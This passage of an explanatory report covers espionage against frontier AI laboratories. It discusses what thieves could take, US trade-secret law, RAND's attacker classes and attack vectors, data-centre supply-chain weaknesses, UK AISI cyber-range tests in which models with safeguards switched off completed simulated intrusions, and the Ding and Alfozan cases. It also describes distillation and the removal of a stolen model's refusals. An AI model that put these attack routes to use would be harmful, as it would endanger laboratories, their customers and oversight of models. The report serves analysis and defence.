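# Espionage against frontier AI laboratories, and how their budgets compare with the CIA's

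## What AI laboratories hold that is worth stealing, and what counts as espionage

A frontier AI laboratory is a company, or a division of one, that trains some of the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Anyone with an account can use their products, but the laboratories keep secret the trained models behind those products, the methods used to build them, much of the data, and the plans for the next models. Foreign governments and competitors have reasons to want these things. Espionage ordinarily means covert collection of information by a government or someone acting for one. People also use the word for theft by a rival company, and the US offence of economic espionage does not exactly match either usage.

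### What a thief could take

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the file), stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or about one terabyte. At two bytes per parameter the size doubles, and at half a byte it halves. The trillion is an illustrative figure, because laboratories generally don't disclose the parameter counts of their best models. A terabyte fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second would transfer it in a little over two hours (8 × 10¹² bits at 10⁹ bits per second is 8,000 seconds). At one megabit per second the transfer would take about three months, so limiting outgoing traffic is an obvious defence against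 exfiltration, the moving of protected data out of the systems that hold it.

A thief with the file avoids the cost of training the model but not the cost of running it. The weights have to fit in the fast memory of AI chips. If each chip has 192 gigabytes, one terabyte of weights fills more than five of them, and running the model takes additional memory. That is a modest purchase for an intelligence service that wants the model for its own analysts or hackers, but a company that hoped to sell the stolen model to millions of users would need data centres. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its refusals and use it outside the laboratory's monitoring. However, the file doesn't include any improvements made after the theft, so it falls behind as the laboratory builds better models.

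Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, code and experimental results that make training cheaper or models better. Some of this is in documents and code, but much of it is knowledge of what works and which expensive experiments failed, which an employee can remember and pass on. A thief can apply a stolen method to his own models, including future ones, so it can remain useful after a model stolen at the same time has become ordinary. A method also loses its value once others publish or discover it, and it is of little use to anyone without chips and capable engineers.

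Some evidence suggests that methods have become a larger part of what a laboratory has to lose. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that improvements in capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, although more computing power in the initial training also still helps. The report is discussing progress there, not theft, but an outsider would want to copy such techniques. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that someone who steals a chip maker's secrets still has to build the hardware, whereas AI innovations are code that a thief can quickly put to new use. Google also designs its own AI chips, and someone who stole those designs would still have to manufacture them.

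Training data is valuable because a thief can use it directly to train his own models. The most valuable is data that took money or labour to obtain, such as licensed archives, worked answers by paid specialists, and exercises on which a model practises. Text collected from the open web is worth less, since the thief can collect it too.

Customer data consists of the questions people ask a model and the documents they upload. It would do little to improve a rival's technology, but a foreign intelligence service could use it to learn what a ministry is drafting, what a company is about to buy, or which official has debts. Business plans (release dates, prices, data centre sites, the terms of a pending deal) are mostly useful to competitors and investors, and may be worthless within months.

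### Five ways for a secret to leave

Suppose a laboratory has found a way to halve the cost of training and has told nobody outside. If the secret gets out, the laboratory's loss and its possible responses will depend on how it got out.

If an engineer copies design documents for a foreign intelligence officer who has threatened the engineer's parents, that is state espionage. The engineer is an insider, meaning someone who misuses authorised access. "Insider" covers people whom a spy service recruits or plants, as well as people who act alone.

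Commercial espionage is covert or unlawful collection of information by or for a competitor, as when a rival company pays a contractor to break into a laboratory's code repository.

The same rival offers another engineer twice her salary. She hands in her laptop and notes, and in her new job she relies on what she has learned in ten years of practice. This is lawful hiring, however much the laboratory loses by her going. But if she reproduces the exact settings of the secret method from memory, she may be stealing a trade secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) reports the US Justice Department's argument that a memorised trade secret can be a stolen one, and its concession that the criminal law does not cover people who use their own lawfully developed knowledge and skill. Without copied files, a prosecutor has to distinguish the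 memorised secret from the engineer's own skill, and the department suggests that in such cases a company may do better with a civil suit.

A researcher who explains his laboratory's method to a friend over dinner, simply because he enjoys explaining it, breaches his confidentiality agreement, and the laboratory can dismiss or sue him. He has probably not committed trade-secret theft, because that offence requires intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *1133. 18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*.

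Finally, the rival opens customer accounts, asks the laboratory's model several million questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and it does not require access to the weights of the laboratory's model. The rival does not learn the secret method, but it gets part of what the method produced. Distillation may well break the laboratory's terms of service. It is much less clear whether it is theft, since the laboratory gave those answers to a customer.

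Real cases can be hard to classify, especially as state or commercial espionage. At the trial of a General Electric engineer in 2022, Cheng Chen, a political scientist who testified for the prosecution, called the line between public and private bodies in China "a very blurred one". A company there may steal for its own profit, and officials may then take an interest in the result. Sometimes a state sets the priorities, offers the money and leaves the stealing to people who want to get rich.

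### Where US law draws the line

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences, both concerning trade secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service, information counts as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The definition covers technical information in any form, tangible or intangible, which looks broad enough to include both a weights file and a training method. Courts have accepted fences, confidentiality agreements and need-to-know access as reasonable measures. If a laboratory handles information carelessly, a defendant can argue that the information was never a secret.

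United States law treats economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) and theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) as separate offences, which differ mainly in who is meant to benefit.

| | Economic espionage (§ 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | A foreign government, or an instrumentality or agent of one | Anyone except the owner, including the thief |
| Kind of benefit | Any, including strategic or reputational | Economic |
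| Harm to the owner | No proof needed | The defendant intended it or knew it would follow |
| Link to commerce | No proof needed | The secret relates to a product or service for interstate or foreign commerce |
| Maximum for an individual | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and $250,000 |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

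Fines can be higher still if twice the gain or loss exceeds these sums. Under either section, the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant knowingly stole, copied or received the information without authorisation. Courts have disagreed about whether he must have known that the information had the general attributes of a trade secret, or only that it belonged to someone else. For an attempt or a conspiracy, the information need not be a trade secret, provided that the defendant reasonably believed it was one.

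Prosecutions for economic espionage run into difficulty over the foreign element. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, whose territory includes Silicon Valley, publishes model jury instructions. Its *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* uses the statutory definition of a foreign instrumentality, which is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A start-up does not qualify merely because it is in Beijing. According to the comment, this instruction is reserved for cases with evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity", while *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)* is for general cases in which the benefit is economic.

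That comment suggests that a spy service must be involved. Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, rejected this reading in the case of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. His order, quoted by Courthouse News, held that section 1831 does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. The wording supports him, since the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021) refers only to a person "intending or knowing that the offense will benefit" a foreign government, instrumentality or agent.

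The prosecutor still has to prove what the defendant knew or intended, and juries and judges have decided such cases both ways. Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer, sent himself turbine designs hidden inside ordinary pictures while he built two turbine-seal companies in China. Judge Nardini's opinion in *United States v. Zheng* (2024) recounts the evidence of a state connection: messages about investment from provincial authorities, an application for land and about 620 million yuan that cited the national five-year plan, and a draft agreement with a state-owned company's institute. The jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, and the appeals court in New York upheld the conviction.

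Ding's case ended differently from Zheng's. In August 2026, Judge Chhabria threw out seven convictions for economic espionage but left seven for theft of trade secrets in place, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge wrote that the evidence suggested at most an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Zheng had wanted Chinese public money too. Hoping to profit from a state is evidently hard to distinguish from intending to benefit it, and the outcome can depend a good deal on which documents investigators happen to find.

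The legal label is therefore an imperfect guide to the threat. A defendant can be acquitted under section 1831 even when the theft is fully proved, and a conviction does not necessarily mean that a spy service ran the operation. If an intelligence officer breaks into a laboratory's network from abroad and never comes within reach of an American court, there may be no verdict at all.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for guarding methods first

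Prosecuting the engineer also doesn't recover the secrets he has already given a foreign laboratory, so much of the worry about espionage is about preventing it. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, was an early and influential statement of this worry.

Aschenbrenner thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant systems able to do the work of human experts, including AI research, might arrive around 2027. He conceded that the weights of GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, would do little for China without the methods used to produce them. The weights that would matter did not exist yet, but he argued that the laboratories were already developing the methods for producing them, and that a method leaked in 2024 would still be in foreign hands when the decisive models were trained. He therefore concluded that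 methods need the highest level of protection years before weights do.

Aschenbrenner roughly estimated the size of the loss. Better methods were cutting the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of a little over three each year, or about tenfold over two years and a hundredfold over four. If American laboratories were years ahead and could keep their secrets, their lead might be worth as much as having a cluster of chips 10 to 100 times larger. By comparison, he estimated that US export controls raised the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold. His calculation assumes that the other side would not find the same methods unaided. He argued that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing, so their private knowledge would increasingly diverge from everyone else's.

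He also wanted work on protecting model weights to start at once, because it would require new hardware, differently designed data centres and years of preparation. He most feared the theft of the weights of a model that could do AI research by itself, since a thief could use it to develop a better one and wipe out the American lead.

His reasoning about order is persuasive, more so than his evidence about security at the time, which was largely anecdotal: talk at San Francisco parties, screens visible through office windows, and important material on easily hacked commercial services. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. The prediction is hard to check, because people can pass on a method in conversation without taking any files. His concession about weights is also out of date. GPT-4 was of little value to a spy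 service, but by February 2026 Bengio and colleagues were describing systems with gold-medal results on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and state-associated groups that used AI tools in their cyber operations. A spy service running such operations would have an immediate use for a capable model with its safeguards removed.

Aschenbrenner thought that laboratories could protect their methods. Perhaps a few dozen people need the details of any given breakthrough, and a company can vet and watch that many. Quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He thought private companies could probably learn to resist ordinary economic espionage.

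He did not believe this of a leading state's top-priority operation, the highest of the research institute RAND's five classes of attacker. He expected such an operation to have billions of dollars, thousands of staff and, in the extreme, special forces. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably still take the weights after an all-out private effort to protect them, and that reducing the chance of success to below 10% would require something close to a government project.

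An attacker with billions of dollars and thousands of staff is an intelligence agency. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the foreign intelligence service of the United States, is not the most likely thief of American models, but its budget shows roughly what such an agency costs to run. The largest laboratories now handle sums large enough to compare with that budget, which raises the question of whether a company that spends as much as an intelligence agency can defend itself against one.

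## Working out who might steal, and by which routes

An intelligence agency spreads its budget over many targets, so its total spending is a poor guide to what any one laboratory faces. The people, time and money that might go into a single operation would be a better guide. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, estimates these and lists the ways an attacker could get hold of a model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's later report on algorithmic secrets, reprints the earlier report's five classes of attacker with every figure unchanged.

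### Five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues rank attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. Each class can do everything the classes below it can. The figures are rough upper limits for one operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | 1, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
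| OC2 | Individual professional hacker | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Major criminal group or industrial espionage organisation | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC3 (insider) | Disgruntled employee | Far less expertise than the group above | No figure | Far less than the group above | Authorised access to sensitive material |
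| OC4 | Intelligence agency or state-sponsored group, on a standard operation | 100, including hackers, agent handlers and specialists in physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5 | Leading state, on a top-priority operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

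Each of these budgets covers a single operation, not a whole agency. Nevo and colleagues think the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At the upper limit of each budget, 100 OC4 operations would cost $1 billion, as much as one OC5 operation. OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states care about most.

The budgets also leave out much of what makes an agency dangerous. Ten million dollars for 100 people over a year is $100,000 each, which would barely cover their salaries in the United States. The figure makes sense only because the agency already has tools, informants and intercepted cables that it can reuse on the next target at little extra cost, so a company could not buy the same operation for $10 million.

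Insiders are hard to place on a scale of this kind. A senior researcher with no hacking skills and no budget may be able to open files that a gang of ten could not reach in months. Nevo and colleagues put the researcher and the gang in one class because defending against each costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap. An employee recruited by a foreign service differs from other insiders because he can draw on that service's money and expertise.

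### States other than China, and criminals

The definitions apply to any country, although American discussion of this threat is mostly about China. Nevo and colleagues count many of the world's foreign intelligence agencies as capable of OC4 operations. Russia's certainly are. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for planting code in updates from SolarWinds, which makes network software, to reach the company's customers.

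Public figures on state programmes are sparse. The RAND (2024) report cites 231 cyber operations by US spy agencies in 2011, and at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in the US Defense Department's 2020 budget. For China it gives only the size of the workforce, more than 175,000 hackers, which the director of the FBI implied in testimony. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, an estimate that traces back to a 2015 BBC report about a defector. These figures are old and count different things, so we cannot use them to rank states, but they suggest that even a poor country can afford OC4 operations if it wants to.

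What a state would steal depends on what it can use. China has the chips, data and engineers to apply a stolen training method, so it has the most obvious use for algorithmic secrets. A thief without those resources could still sell the method to someone who has them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. North Korea would probably get more from a finished model, which it could run on a few chips.

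Criminals mostly want money, and a laboratory's customer data may be as useful for extortion as its weights. They could still steal weights to demand a ransom, to sell them, or to commit fraud with a model that has no safeguards. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the TIME journalist Billy Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that cyber gangs had already hacked their way to the intellectual property of the chip designer Nvidia, and that China's intelligence services were far more capable than those gangs. If a gang can break into a laboratory, a state such as China probably can too.

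### The 38 routes

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in information security), six government national security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts, and two specialists in insider threats. They used the interviews and the published literature to compile 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to a model's weights, and sorted them into nine categories.

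The researchers listed a vector if it met one of three tests: they had found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system, most of the experts who commented on it thought it was emerging and likely, or several experts testified to real uses that were not public. The great majority of the vectors have actually been used, so the list has a fairly solid basis.

The nine categories cover familiar ground:

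- **Intrusion.** An attacker uses a flaw in software to run his own code on the laboratory's machines. The flaw may be one for which a repair exists but which the laboratory has not yet installed, or a "zero-day", which the software's maker does not know about.
- **Getting past access controls.** This takes up three categories. An attacker can steal or trick someone out of a password, break the system that checks passwords, or go around it, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the data on a less protected machine.
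- **Misuse of legitimate interfaces.** Some AI-specific attacks go through the same connection that customers use. They include distillation, attempts to reconstruct the weights from a model's answers, and inputs that cause a system to run code. The same category also includes flaws in AI software.
- **Physical access and eavesdropping.** These two categories range from a small device left in an office to an armed break-in, and from wiretaps to measuring the signals that computers give off.
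- **Supply chain.** Rather than attack the laboratory, someone compromises a company that sells it equipment, software or services.
- **Human intelligence.** An intelligence service or a rival bribes or blackmails an employee, gets its own candidate hired, or puts pressure on the organisation as a whole.

For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a slightly longer list of 44 vectors in the same nine categories, six of them new. The additions include elicitation (drawing information out of someone in conversation) and reading a screen over an employee's shoulder, neither of which is much use for stealing weights. The 20 experts they consulted consistently ranked human intelligence as their top concern. The experts also thought that former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems gave even an OC1 attacker a way in.

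### How much weight the estimates can bear

Nevo and colleagues also scored every vector's feasibility from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means that one attempt has up to a 20% chance of success, a score of 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%.

These scores probably overstate the chances of success against a well-defended laboratory, because the experts had to imagine an average technology company with basic defences. "Success" also means completing a step that helps the attacker towards the weights, not obtaining them. If a theft needs three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the whole operation succeeds 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of the time. Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chances. If a complete operation has only a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about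 64%.

The scores rest almost entirely on expert judgement. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some offered remarks or ranges instead of numbers. The researchers showed the experts draft scores, held workshops where they could argue with one another, and settled on what the researchers call a conceptual "center of mass". They overruled an expert only when known cases contradicted the expert's view. This is a reasonable way to collect opinion, but the scores are not measured frequencies.

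The experts also agreed least on the questions where a government would most want agreement. Their views were close on ordinary hacking and on attackers up to OC3, but diverged on state operations, on physical and human methods, and especially on stocks of zero-days and attacks that exploit a computer's physical emissions. The count of vectors that only states can use also varies. The summary gives about a dozen, a later chapter gives eight, and the published score table appears to contain nine.

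Nevo and colleagues think they may have underestimated the threat. Several national security experts told them that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a researcher who counts known cases will count too few. Missing these secret operations probably makes the scores too optimistic, whereas assuming an average company makes them too pessimistic, and there is no good way to work out the net effect. The scores are more useful for comparing attackers than as probabilities.

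### A mid-sized laboratory and its three likeliest attackers

An imaginary laboratory has 300 employees, rents space in someone else's data centres, and sells access to its model over the internet. The model is slightly behind the best, but the laboratory has found an unusually cheap way to train it. The most likely attackers are a criminal group, an employee leaving for a competitor, and a foreign intelligence service that gives the laboratory ordinary priority. The first two belong to OC3 and the intelligence service belongs to OC4.

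The table converts some of Nevo and colleagues' scores into the chance that one attempt succeeds against an average technology company. Each OC3 score is for whichever attacker in that class is best at the technique. The table includes OC5 for comparison.

| Technique | Criminals and insiders (OC3) | Standard state operation (OC4) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff into giving access | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
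| Finding and using one zero-day | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Compromising a supplier's equipment or services | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing an employee or gaining his cooperation | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Placing a candidate in a job | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Evading physical access controls | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Distillation | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

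The criminal group has other victims to choose from, so it will probably begin with the easiest route, such as deceiving an employee, exploiting out-of-date software or going through a supplier with weak security. If it finds customer records that it can hold to ransom, it may never look for the weights.

A departing employee who worked on the training method can take the important part of it away in her head. The weights are harder for her to steal, because few people need to read the whole file and copying a terabyte ought to set off an alarm if anyone is watching outgoing traffic.

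The intelligence service can combine routes. It might spend months persuading one employee to describe where the weights are and who looks after them, then steal the weights through a compromised supplier. It can also wait for a better moment, while a gang that has to pay its members may not be able to. The service would gain less from this laboratory's model than from the best one, but may find it much easier to steal.

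An OC5 operation against this laboratory seems unlikely, because a state can run only a handful and would presumably target one of the leading laboratories. That could change quickly if the cheap training method turned out to be a breakthrough. A state might then mount a thousand-person operation against the laboratory while it still had the defences of a 300-person company.

### Gladstone AI on data centres and Chinese-made parts

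Our imaginary laboratory does not own its data centres and has little say in who made the equipment inside them. Harris and Harris (2025) investigated this part of the supply chain in *America's Superintelligence Project*. The brothers work at Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI and security. They spent a year on the work, interviewed more than 100 specialists, and in November 2024 toured a data centre with former special forces and intelligence personnel. They published a redacted version of their report in April 2025.

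They found that data centres depend heavily on Chinese manufacturers for power and cooling equipment. They write that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. Many critical parts have waiting lists of several years. One former operator described an attack that would cost $20,000 to $30,000 and disable a $2 billion data centre, whose own security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. The method is redacted, so outsiders cannot check it.

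That attack is sabotage, and a laboratory could suffer it without losing a secret, because an electrical transformer holds no model weights. The baseboard management controller is more relevant to espionage. This small chip on a server's main board monitors temperature and power, runs even when the server is off, and can read some of the server's most basic software. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70% of these chips. Harris and Harris expect China to be targeting ASPEED already, but they offer no public evidence that China has succeeded.

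Their boldest claim is that "all of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party. The evidence is much weaker than the wording suggests. Unnamed insiders told them that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights, and one unnamed researcher described a joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". The public cases in their footnotes include a phishing campaign against OpenAI staff, the theft of Google's trade secrets and an intrusion at Microsoft. These cases show that Chinese hackers and employees with links to China have targeted such companies, but not that every frontier laboratory has a spy or an intruder in it.

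Harris and Harris also told Perrigo about two incidents they had heard of from officials and data centre operators. In one, an attacker stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. In the other, an attack on a particular component would have shut a similar facility for months if it had worked. Neither account names the company, the date or the attacker. OpenAI said that a former researcher's separate claims about its security appeared outdated.

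The findings about vulnerability deserve more confidence than the claim of penetration. People who used to plan attacks on such facilities walked through one and found weaknesses, which is useful evidence even though it was only one building. Some of the proposed remedies are not feasible. A former intelligence official said the only guaranteed defence was to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing every component. No laboratory can do that, so each will have to decide which parts matter enough to inspect or replace.

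A spy who got into a data centre could find more than a laboratory's models. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that government agencies and critical industries increasingly rely on AI systems that run in data centres, which gives a hostile state another reason to attack these sites.

### AI is making some attacks cheaper

RAND's classes date from 2024, when an attacker who wanted more skilled hacking generally had to find better hackers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has been measuring how much of that work AI can now do.

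AISI tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), and two newer models then exceeded that trend.

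AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts. AISI described its ranges at the time as small, undefended networks that the attacker had already gained access to.

The range AISI reported on in December 2026 was much harder. It simulated a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity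 test* (2026) reports just over five hours for the newer model, though that figure may refer to a single run.

Those sums are small compared with the budgets RAND assigns to attackers. An OC1 attacker has up to $1,000, and an OC2 attacker's $10,000 would pay for 59 runs at $168 each. If the results carried over to real companies, individuals could attempt technical intrusions that used to need a team.

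AISI's test results do not carry over directly to real networks. According to Help Net Security, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the test network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff or AI to respond to an intrusion. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

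The goal was also narrow, since a model only had to recover one administrator's credential, not find a terabyte of weights and send them out unnoticed. AISI had warned in April that its earlier ranges imposed no penalty for actions that would trigger an alarm. A competent security team would probably notice noisy attempts and respond well before the fifty-ninth. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were no evidence that a model could evade such a team, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

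The results are still worth taking seriously. Haigh also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, more money or a human guiding the model could improve its performance.

Attackers' access to such models matters as much as the price. OpenAI does not give customers a version with the safeguards removed, but anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that in AISI's tests, open-weight models were about four months behind the best models on narrow tasks and seven months behind on ranges. If that lag holds, criminals will be able to run something comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027, though AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not reproduce the most recent jumps. Stealing a frontier model's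 weights would give attackers its capabilities without that delay.

Automated hacking will most likely make OC1 to OC3 attackers in RAND's framework more dangerous on the digital routes. States keep more of their advantage on the other routes, because cheap hacking tools do not make it much easier to place an employee, tamper with a chip or threaten someone's family. Since the experts on algorithmic secrets worried most about people, a laboratory could spend heavily on defences against AI hacking and still lose its best ideas when an employee reveals them in conversation.

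Defenders can use the same models. Staff at AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its research platform, and they found and fixed several real faults. A frontier laboratory is unusually well placed to do this because it has its newest model before anyone else and can run it without safeguards. It has perhaps a few months to find vulnerabilities in its own network before outsiders can search for them with an equally capable model.

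## Weighing the evidence of spying by states and insiders

The public record of what attackers have actually done, rather than what they could do, is short, and some parts of it deserve far more trust than others. A jury has examined one case in detail, while some of the most alarming statements come from people who have offered no evidence in public. The table lists the main items as they stood in early December 2026, starting with the best proved.

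| Item | Best support for it | What someone took or wanted | How it came to light | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Jury verdict on theft, upheld by the trial judge | Documents on AI chips and data centre software | Google noticed later uploads | Prosecutors failed to prove one |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Criminal charge, which he denies | Recordings of meetings | OpenAI staff found a recorder | Not part of the charge |
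| Job applicants using false identities, Anthropic | Statement in a stock market filing | Jobs | Anthropic disclosed it | Unclear |
| Intrusion into an OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Press report, partly confirmed by OpenAI | Staff discussions of new technology | A newspaper learned of it a year later | OpenAI thought there was none |
| Suspicious approaches to staff | Press reports, largely from unnamed people | Information and influence over staff | Employees' suspicions | Suspected |
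| Chinese spies inside OpenAI and Anthropic | A former researcher's opinion | Unspecified | He said so on a podcast | Asserted |

### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for its AI data centres. The job gave him access to confidential documents about the centres' hardware and software. According to the US Department of Justice's summary of the first indictment, he copied the documents to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He needed no hacking skill to do this. Courthouse News reported from the court hearings that he copied text into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them.

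Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, more than 1,000. Their final total was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a much lower figure of more than 2,000 pages, which appears to cover only the pages that contained trade secrets. Those pages described Google's AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They would help a company build a machine for training models, but none of the trade secrets in the verdict included model weights.

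Google took about a year and a half to notice Ding's theft. Its investigators became alarmed when he uploaded more files in December 2023, according to NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets*. According to the first indictment, Ding told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. The indictment also states that Google searched his earlier activity and found the main theft only at the end of the month, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive.

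By then, Ding had been involved with two Chinese companies. A start-up called Rongshu wanted him as its chief technology officer in 2022, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make him appear to be at the office.

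In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The evidence for the espionage counts included two documents written months after the main copying had ended. One was Ding's late 2023 application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. The other was a Zhisuan memo, dated 14 December 2023, about selling to government agencies and universities. Judge Chhabria asked what Ding had known or intended earlier, between May 2022 and April 2023. A prosecutor argued that the jury could infer a plan to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022. Chhabria did not think a rational jury could be sure of that, and he threw out the espionage convictions in August. According to MLex, he also wrote that nothing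 at the trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

Chhabria had no such doubts about the theft. In a June order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he described "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

The acquittal means the case is not a proven example of state espionage, though it doesn't rule out that Chinese officials were interested in the documents or would eventually have received them. Many descriptions of the case are now out of date. The Justice Department announced it in January as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. As late as October 2026, the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Mint, wrote that Ding had been convicted of giving the material to China.

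On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

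Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The State Department has also sanctioned his business network, five Chinese entities in all (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions reflect what the US government believes, but it did not have to persuade a jury before imposing them, so they add little to the proof.

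### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, is at a much earlier stage. He has pleaded not guilty, and the account of his conduct below comes from prosecutors and OpenAI.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI concluded it had been there for about two days, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. Alfozan, the Saudi national arrested over the recorder, had no authority to attend those meetings, but security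 cameras had filmed him near the room on several dates.

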